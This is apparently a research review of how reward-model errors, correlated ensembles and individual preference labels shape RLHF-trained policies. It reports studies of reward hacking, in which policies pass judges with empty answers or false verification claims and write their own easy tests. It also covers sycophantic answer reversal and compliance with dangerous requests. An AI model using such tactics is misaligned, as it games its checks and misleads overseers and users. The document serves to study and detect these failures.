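| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.1 |

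Among ensembles with equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree least has the least reliable average. Adding members hardly helps when their errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.65, an unlimited number of reward models would still leave an error variance of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for four.

An experimenter who sees only the scores cannot tell which row applies. Disagreement of 0.26 could come from four models with error variance 1 and correlation 0.65, or from four independent models with error variance 0.35. The average's error variance is 0.74 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Afrin and Shihab prove the general point. Adding any property of responses to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two situations. If four models score a response close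 to 3, its quality may be 3, or it may be 0 with every model overrating it by 3.

Retraining with a different ensemble member changes only the part of the reward on which the members differ, so it cannot reveal errors they share. A policy can behave the same way under all of them because the behavior is good or because they all overrate it.

### How selection magnifies the remaining error

Choosing the highest-scoring of K responses favors those whose errors happen to be positive. If the average's error is normally distributed with variance v, the chance that it exceeds a large value t falls roughly as e^(−t²/(2v)). Among K responses, the largest error is therefore around the point where K × e^(−t²/(2v)) equals 1, which gives

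t = √(2v log K).

Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response's average overstatement is at most this large, apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt. The proof also covers other error distributions with similarly thin tails. They show that the average loss in quality, compared with picking the truly best of the K responses, is at most twice this bound.

With v = 0.25, the value for four independent reward models, the bound is 1.18 at K = 16 and 1.67 at K = 256. With v = 0.74, the value for the correlated ensemble, it is 2.02 and 2.86. The correlated ensemble has a higher bound when choosing among 16 responses than the independent one has when choosing among 256. Squaring the number of responses raises the bound by only 41 percent.

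The formula gives an upper limit, which can be loose. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound, and the lost quality never exceeded 12 percent. The slow growth depends on the errors having thin tails and on a fixed way of generating responses. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given what the search has already found. Policy training can break that condition, because a policy that has learned to trigger a systematic error produces more responses with positive errors.

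### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

Measured correlations between reward models' errors are high. Afrin and Shihab took five public reward models from three model families and estimated their errors against a sixth from another family. A four-member ensemble drawn from all three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. They tested it on 32 responses per prompt from each of two small language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters. Moving from one reward model to that ensemble cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for the smaller language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the larger. The lost quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. These comparisons used one ensemble of each size, so part of the difference may come from which models were included rather than how many.

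A second audit avoided that problem by testing every combination of the five models on GSM8K mathematics problems, where an exact answer check measured true quality. Using all five raised the share of problems with a correct selected answer by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The plain mean of all five selected a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the 120 test problems, while a perfect selector would have reached 36.7 percent. None of the five other rules tested, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, clearly beat the mean. The language model solved only about 3 percent of its attempts, so the audit provides little evidence about policies that usually succeed.

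Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss of independence among nine larger language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven developers. The models classified how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

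When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different developers helped little, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Some of this correlation arises because difficult items cause errors in people and models alike. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels on the same items were worth 5.8 independent votes, even though the calculation assumed that the labels were independent given the item. It is therefore fairer to compare the nine models with about six independent votes than with nine.

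Kohli's models were classifiers, not reward models trained on preferences, so the figure of two votes does not apply directly to reward-model ensembles. But the figure was almost the same, 1.99, when the models chose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The panel chose correctly 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for its best member.

### Adding an outside quality check

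The reward models' scores alone cannot show an error that all the models share, so the experimenter needs evidence about quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an exact answer check. Subtracting the outside rating from each model's score estimates that model's error, including the part common to all of them.

Errors in the outside rating can mislead in either direction. If its noise is unrelated to the reward models' errors, it adds equally to every model's estimated error and looks like an error they share. Suppose four reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and the outside rating has noise with variance 0.5. The estimated error variance of the mean is then 0.75 instead of 0.25, so averaging the four models appears to reduce error variance only as much as averaging two independent ones would. The noise doesn't change the disagreement among the models,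 so measuring disagreement won't reveal the problem.

If the outside rating has the same errors as the ensemble's score, subtracting one from the other hides them. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this: they found less reward hacking when they judged trained policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data.

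A second outside rating can remove the noise if its errors are unrelated to those of the first rating and the ensemble. The experimenter estimates the ensemble's error separately with each rating, then computes the covariance of the two estimates, which cancels the independent noise. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance was 0.625, and the estimated variance was 1.63 with one noisy rating and 0.62 with two.

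Finding two such ratings is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models based on Llama and Mistral as possible outside ratings. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, which have no exact check.

Another obstacle is that the error estimates are imprecise. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the selected response's error, which requires only bounded scores and two suitable outside ratings. On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling uncertainty was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and K that they tried, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

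Finding a shared exploit can take much less data than bounding every possible error. Eisenstein and colleagues found the preference for lists by comparing simple features of the trained policy's responses with those of the preference data. An experimenter can use such comparisons to choose responses for people to rate, especially those that every reward model scores highly and that have become much more common during training.

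## Tracing the shift to individual preference labels

Reward models learn from preference labels, so some of their errors come from particular labels. Changing a label changes the reward model's weights, which changes its scores and, in turn, the policy. Influence functions estimate these effects without retraining for every label. Most published estimates cover only the effects on the reward model, and the best evidence about effects on policies comes from training methods that have no separate reward model.

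### From a label to the reward model's weights

Reward-model training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n preference pairs. At the minimum, the pulls of the individual pairs cancel out. If pair i gets slightly more weight, the weights move until the other pairs pull back equally hard. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use the standard formula for this movement:

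change in θ per unit of extra weight on pair i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, which gives the direction and strength of the pair's effect on that loss's contribution to training. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how strongly the data constrain the parameters in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameters move further in directions that the data constrain weakly. Removing a pair corresponds to an extra weight of −1/n.

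Flipping a label has a larger effect than removing it. If the reward model scores the preferred response m points above the other, the estimated effect of flipping is 1 + e^m times that of removal. This ratio is 8.4 when m = 2 and 2 when the scores are tied. When m = −2, so that the reward model already scores the other response higher, the ratio is only 1.14.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses that differ only in length, by 100 words, and people preferred the longer response in 600 of them. The reward model has a single weight, the reward per 100 words, and training sets it to log(600/400), or 0.405. For a label that favors the longer response, the gradient is −0.4, and the Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Removing that label lowers the weight by 0.4/(0.24 × 1,000), or 0.0017, and flipping it lowers the weight by 0.0042. Exact retraining gives the same figures.

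### From the weights to the policy

The chain rule carries the estimate to the policy. A small change in θ changes the score of response y by that change times ∇r(y), the gradient of the score. This is the error δ in the covariance formula for the optimal policy, so for any measured behavior f,

change in average f per unit of extra weight on pair i = −(1/β) Cov(f, ∇r)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The covariance, taken over the policy's own responses, shows which of the reward model's weights matter for the behavior.

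In the length example, if the policy's response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and β is 0.1, flipping one label shortens the average response by about 4 words. Flipping 20 labels, or 2 percent of the dataset, shortens it by about 83 words. Two runs with the same reward could easily differ by 4 words, so retraining can rarely confirm the influence of one label, and researchers test groups of labels instead.

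The formula also has the same limits as the closed form, including its failure on rare responses. Min and colleagues measure each label's influence on the reward model's loss over a small set of trusted comparisons. They stop at the reward model's scores and do not trace that influence to the fine-tuned model's behavior.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Min and colleagues trained their reward model with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. The model still has 42 million adjustable weights, so its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, making it too large to store or invert.

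They used an approximation called DataInf. For each pair, it estimates the curvature from that pair's gradient alone, which gives a matrix that is easy to invert. It then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of a layer's size, and its actual error is unknown because the exact calculation is infeasible.

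Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used the conjugate gradient method instead. It finds H⁻¹ times a vector by repeatedly improving a guess. Each step needs only the product of H with a vector, which software can compute without building H. Gradient similarity takes less computation, but it ignores curvature and checks only whether a training pair and a validation pair move the weights in the same direction.

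The formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction, which is generally false for neural networks. Both studies add a small constant to the curvature so that it can be inverted. This shrinks the estimated movement most in the directions the data constrain least, where labels have the most influence.

### How one preference can move another

A label can also change the predicted outcome of comparisons that nobody made. Under the Bradley-Terry model, score gaps add, so odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 6 to 1. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that this makes some predictions very sensitive to the observed preferences when those preferences are nearly unanimous.

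Suppose A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 1 percent of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so A beats C 50 percent of the time. If A's win rate against B rises by half a percentage point, to 99.5 percent, the odds become 199 to 1 and A's win rate against C rises by 17 points, to about 67 percent. The effect is much smaller with moderate preferences. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 40 percent of the time, raising A's win rate against B by half a point raises its win rate against C from 50 to 50.5 percent.

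With 200 comparisons of A and B, the step from 99 to 99.5 percent takes one flipped label. That flip widens the score gap between A and C from 0 to 0.70. The influence formula underestimates the effect, predicting that A will beat C 62 percent of the time, because the curvature falls as a preference approaches unanimity. If the reference policy gives A and C equally often, the optimal policy gives A about 67 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 99.9 percent at β = 0.1.

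Such sensitivity occurs only with unusual data. If all values of the two observed probabilities were equally likely, the predicted probability would change more than twice as fast as the first observed one in 7 percent of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 percent. But near-unanimous preferences are probably common in some areas, such as refusing dangerous requests. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken strong preferences. They also show that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect.

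They tested the idea on policies by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second 99 percent of the time in every dataset. How often the second beat the third varied across datasets, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), using three seeds per dataset, and asked each model 200 times which animal it preferred.

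The learned preference between the first and third animals swung from near 0 to near 100 percent after fairly small changes in the data. However, some large swings came where the theory predicts little movement. Under Bradley-Terry odds, the unseen preference should change most in the first five-point step, rising from 0 to 84 percent. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and imperfect optimization caused the mismatch. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that preferences affect one another, but does not show that the exact formula can predict how language models behave.

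### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether they could use influence to find labels known to be wrong. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer responses. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17 percent to favor more sycophantic responses. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset and ranked the labels by how much they raised the loss on trusted comparisons, in which the preferred response was either concise or non-sycophantic.

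The measure of success was the probability that a flipped label ranks above an unflipped one, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking by influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The other ranking methods, which used the reward model's confidence or the distance between internal representations, scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Ranking by influence also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms.

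A score of 0.80 still leaves a lot of checking. To catch 80 percent of the labels flipped for length, a reviewer would have to inspect about 37 percent of the dataset, and only one in seven of the inspected labels would be a planted flip. To catch the same share of labels flipped for sycophancy, the reviewer would have to inspect about half the dataset, and one in 16 of the inspected labels would be a planted flip.

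Some of the false alarms may be real mistakes in the original data. When Min and colleagues applied the length test to unaltered labels, human reviewers found that 47 of the 100 most suspicious were mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they need to resemble the training data. Taking them from another dataset reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.62.

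Min and colleagues then flipped the most suspicious labels and retrained the reward model. The table shows its accuracy separately for comparisons where the shorter response is correct and those where the longer one is. The last column averages the two, weighted by the number of comparisons.

| Training labels | Shorter is correct | Longer is correct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
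| 3.28% of labels flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Flipping the labels clearly changed how the reward model scored length, but its overall accuracy never exceeded chance, even with the original labels. The length experiment is therefore good evidence that a few percent of labels can control a bias, but not that correcting them improves the reward. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, since flipping 6.26 percent of labels raised combined accuracy from about 64 to 70 percent, though on only 321 comparisons.

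Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried removing labels instead. They used a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B and about 8,500 comparisons of very short summaries, leaving out the original posts. Removing the 10 percent of pairs with the most harmful estimated influence raised accuracy by 1.5 percent. The gain was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons, although accuracy was higher than when pairs were removed at random or by gradient similarity.

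Gradient similarity was much better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30 percent it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30 percent by influence left it at about 56 percent. The inverse Hessian may therefore help identify bad labels, but it does not make every ranking more accurate.

### Sampling the weights instead of inverting a matrix

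Susceptibilities avoid the inverse Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained weights. The sampler adds random noise to ordinary training steps and pulls the weights back toward the trained model, so it mostly visits nearby weights with low loss. For each sample, the experimenter records a measure φ of the model's behavior and the loss ℓᵢ on training pair i.

Giving pair i more weight makes samples with a low loss on that pair more probable. If φ tends to be high in those samples, its average rises. To a first approximation,

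change in average φ per unit of extra weight on pair i = −c × Cov(φ, ℓᵢ),

where c is a constant that sets how strongly the sampler favors low loss. The covariance is over samples of the reward model's weights, whereas the covariance in the policy formula is over responses. When the loss is approximately quadratic near the trained weights, the result matches the influence function.

Suppose four samples have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on a pair, and the corresponding values of φ are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The covariance is −0.025, so extra weight on the pair would raise φ. A susceptibility is the negative of this covariance, computed after subtracting the average loss over all pairs from the pair's own loss ℓᵢ. The average is subtracted because extra weight on one pair has to come from the others.

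Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used susceptibilities to reduce a reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. The model was based on Gemma 2 9B, and the data were 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They measured behavior by the losses on RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the easy split, while the wrong answer has it on the hard split.

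Their method, patterning, runs the calculation backward. They specified a higher loss on the easy split and a lower loss on the normal and hard splits, then computed the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should move the losses in those proportions. About 5 percent of pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by flipping those pairs' labels. They then retrained the reward model with five seeds.

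Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on the hard split and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on the easy split. It also fell by 1.5 points on the normal split, where styles match, and by 1.4 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. The reward model therefore relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. Reweighting pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the susceptibilities contain information beyond length.

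The retraining also lowered accuracy on the easy split by 44.1 points for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points and left the gain on the hard split intact.

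This is strong evidence that 3 percent of the data caused most of the side effect, because the researchers changed those pairs and repeated the training. It doesn't show that the estimate for any single pair is accurate. The requested changes were about as large as the losses, so the theory gave a direction for the reweighting but couldn't reliably predict its size.

Wang and colleagues reused the weights computed on the 9B model to train three other reward models. The table shows the accuracy changes in percentage points.

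| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about equally well across a more than tenfold range of model sizes within one family. The gain for Llama has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could be zero. Transfer within a family matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and an experimenter might do that work on a small model and use the results for a larger one.

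Wang and colleagues trained no policies, but they suggest choosing behavior measures from the policy as a next step. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) works out part of the theory. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable, and defines susceptibilities for changes to the reward function. For a reward error δ, one would compute the covariance, across sampled policies, between a behavior and the average δ each policy earns. This would estimate how sensitive the policy is to the error without retraining.

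Elliott and colleagues ran their experiments in a much simpler setting, in which a small network steers a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They varied the starting positions, not the reward, and measured how the network's layers responded. The susceptibilities kept changing late in training, when the policy had almost stopped changing, so two policies that behave alike may still differ internally. They discuss extending the method to language models but do not test it on one.

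### Changing labels and retraining the policy

Very few published studies change selected labels, retrain the reward model, and then retrain a policy against it with reinforcement learning. Xu did something similar in *The Policy Cliff* by removing about 200 ambiguous prompts, but did not repeat the runs. Most of the evidence comes from DPO, where labels affect the policy directly because the policy itself acts as the reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become.

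*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the influence function for this case. A pair has little influence if the policy's implicit reward already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Otherwise, its influence depends on how well its gradient aligns with those of the validation pairs. The paper cautions that high influence does not mean high quality, because the calculation assumes the validation set is completely reliable.

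Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented language model, to the model's DPO data. The model complied with dangerous requests when they came with harmless formatting instructions. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the model had refused such requests before DPO. The researchers ranked the preference pairs using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63 percent, and flipping their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent.

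Flipping labels had a larger effect than removing examples, as the influence formula predicts, but only by a factor of about 1.2. The formula is meant for small changes, so it cannot be accurate when most of the behavior disappears. The probes also outperformed gradient-based attribution with less than a tenth of the compute. *Concept Influence* helps explain why probes work by showing that they approximate a form of influence calculation. They remain competitive when the training data closely resemble the evaluation cases.

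Other researchers have changed DPO so that it depends less on suspicious labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defends against deliberate flips by removing or down-weighting the K pairs with the highest impact. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each label is flipped. These methods are meant to protect the policy, but an experimenter could also use the first to test whether the policy's behavior depends on a few labels, by training with and without the K pairs and checking whether the resulting policies are very different.

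### When no small group of labels is responsible

Removing labels can fail to prevent a behavior even when the preference data clearly cause it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO. In about half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

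Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent. Reversing all their labels produced 0.6 percent, so the direction of the labels strongly affected the result. Reversal also teaches the model to prefer worse answers, so it is useful as a test but not as a remedy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs using the same kind of probe-based ranking that worked for Xiao and Aranguri, but this barely helped. Only 11 of the about 260,000 examples in the full dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement.

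The length example shows how both results can be true. If an experimenter removes a random half of the 1,000 pairs, people still prefer the longer response in about 60 percent of the remaining pairs, and the reward for length stays near 0.405. Flipping all the labels changes that reward to −0.405. At the minimum of the loss, the estimated effects of removing each pair add up to zero, so ranking pairs by those effects shows how they differ from one another, but a bias they all share does not stand out.

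Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report similar failures in supervised fine-tuning. They ranked examples using language-model raters, probes and gradient-based influence methods, removed the ones that seemed responsible for a behavior, and retrained. For most behaviors, such as bold formatting or presenting both sides of an issue, no method beat removing examples at random.

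When a bias is spread across a whole dataset, knowing which models wrote the responses can be more informative than ranking the pairs. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on data from different pairs of models and compared each policy's sycophancy with the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates. The log ratio explained 76 percent of the variation. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so measuring the two models beforehand would have revealed a problem that reading individual pairs did not.

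## Checking whether sensitive cases are where deployed models go wrong

Before training, a developer can use sign-preservation radii, disagreement among reward models or estimated policy shifts to rank prompts by how easily a small reward error would change what the policy learns. The ranking helps the developer decide which prompts to check for problems only if the highest-ranked prompts are also the ones on which the trained model later exploits the reward or surprises its users.

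Fragile cases probably contain more mistakes, since Ono and colleagues found that the proxy and gold reward models agreed less often about fragile advantages. But a confident mistake looks stable, and an exploit that every reward model favors produces no disagreement, so the worst failures could rank near the bottom for sensitivity.

### A test that could fail

The experimenter scores every prompt for sensitivity using the reference policy and the reward model, and records the ranking before training. After training, the experimenter identifies which prompts went wrong using a check that is independent of the ranking and the reward, such as an exact answer check or people who compare responses from before and after training without knowing the ranks. A prompt counts as a failure only if bad responses to it became more common during training, so that the model's old mistakes aren't counted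 as effects of the reward.

Reviewers have to check prompts ranked low for sensitivity as thoroughly as those ranked high. If they read only the sensitive prompts, every failure they find will be on a sensitive prompt. Near-duplicate prompts belong in one group, since 20 versions of a question that fail together are closer to one failure than to 20.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 prompt groups fail, and the 100 most sensitive groups contain 8 of the failures.

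| | Top 100 | Other 900 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 8% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Groups to audit per failure found | 12.5 | 75 | 50 |

Precision, the share of flagged groups that fail, is 8 percent. Recall, the share of failures that the ranking flagged, is 40 percent. The flagged groups fail four times as often as the average group, so the lift is four. A random ranking would put about two failures in the top 100, and eight or more less than once in a thousand tries. But 20 failures are too few to measure recall precisely. The 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent, and narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 90 failures, or 4,600 groups at this failure rate.

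This result justifies auditing only the top 100 groups if catching a failure is worth between 12.5 and 75 times the cost of auditing one group. The audit would still miss 12 of the 20 failures, and the skipped groups fail at a rate of 1.3 percent, not far below the 2 percent rate across all groups. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is safe, though the ranking is still a good way to allocate a limited review budget.

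The sensitivity ranking also has to find more failures than simpler rankings do. If ranking prompts by how often the model already fails on them also finds eight failures, the sensitivity calculation was unnecessary. Mistakes in the final check can hide a real effect. If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound groups, it adds about ten false failures, nearly all outside the top 100, and the measured lift drops from four to about three. Several training seeds are also necessary, because no ranking can predict failures that depend on the seed.

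### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have ranked prompts by reward sensitivity, trained a policy and then counted failures in this way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* comes closest, but it ranks a judge's flaws rather than prompts. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, with verdicts from language-model judges as the reward. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". A hidden rule-based checker identified which answers were actually wrong.

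For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the 256 responses in a training step gives the pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses containing it per step. In one run, 2.13 percent of responses included a claim that the policy's advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted 61 percent of these, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted 90 percent of vague appeals to theorems, but these appeared in only 0.59 percent of responses, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, at step 60.

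Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. The table compares scores available before training. The last column gives the probability that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, over the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Score | Runs in which it named the first exploit | Probability of correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
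| Policy's production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The researchers also made advance predictions of the first exploit in ten further runs. The predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs in which the researchers had blocked one pattern, and in all six runs that started with only two planted patterns. They were more accurate than predictions based on the simpler scores.

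A secondary analysis brings the study closer to policy sensitivity. If the policy produces a pattern at rate p, the judge accepts the pattern at rate a, and the judge accepts all responses at an average rate q, the score is

p(a − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

The numerator is the covariance between the pattern's presence and the reward. It determines how the pattern's frequency changes when the reward gets slightly more weight, according to the covariance formula for the optimal policy. This score also identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs, and an exploited pattern scored higher than an unexploited one with probability 0.993.

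Prompt difficulty also mattered. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether they used hard or easy problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. Few responses in a group earn a reward on hard problems, so an exploit that the judge accepts gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones. A developer could use difficulty to choose prompts for an audit, although the hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

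These results may not carry over to ordinary training, because the researchers planted the patterns. Before they did so, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, too few for the policy to exploit within 300 steps. A developer also can't compute the exposure of a flaw that nobody has thought of. And exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had taken over by step 300, although its exposure before training was 0.9 to 1.5, lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited first.

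Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when exploitation will take over rather than which exploit will dominate. Their policies solve programming problems but can also earn the reward by writing their own easy tests. A simulator tracks the probability that each prompt leads to a correct solution, a hack or something else, and estimates from real runs how a reward on one prompt changes behavior on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model, then predicted the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses would be hacks, for eight training setups not used to fit it.

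The typical error was 11.3 percent, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual timing was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each setup did worse, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much the timing varies between seeds. A higher initial hacking rate did not always mean earlier takeover. Deng and colleagues also rank prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on one prompt spreads to the others, which is close to the ranking a developer would want. But they give only three examples from this ranking and do not report whether the top prompts caused more hacking than the rest. Their follow-up training runs instead tested the order of the prompts, and four orders chosen with the simulator delayed takeover by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orders.

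Other forecasts begin only after training has started. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, asked partly trained models whether a given program was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it and why. The answers predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated the probability of rare exploits at early checkpoints and used the trend to predict which exploits would become common. This method separated all 16 cases perfectly, but the researchers say the task was too easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. They also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

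One negative result suggests that some effects will be hard to predict from the starting policy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's stated preference passed to the policy through the judge's scores. The part of the reward that carried the preference made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, and removing it stopped the transfer. But rewording the preference could also stop the transfer, and no quantity measured on the starting policy ranked the wordings correctly.

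### Creature words in GPT-5 models

The best-documented case of a small reward preference reaching users is the model's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures, which OpenAI described in April 2026. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

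The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin" to the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The comparison showed that the reward for the Nerdy personality favored outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

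The habit also grew on prompts where that reward never applied. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For rare words, this would happen if training raised their log-probability by about the same amount on every prompt. The closed-form calculation treats each prompt separately, so it would have predicted no change on prompts without the Nerdy instructions. A ranking based on that prediction would have put those prompts at the bottom, yet a third of the mentions of "goblin" came from responses outside the Nerdy personality.

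Later training data probably spread the habit further. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them made the words more common still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused there, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

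OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to mention these animals or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

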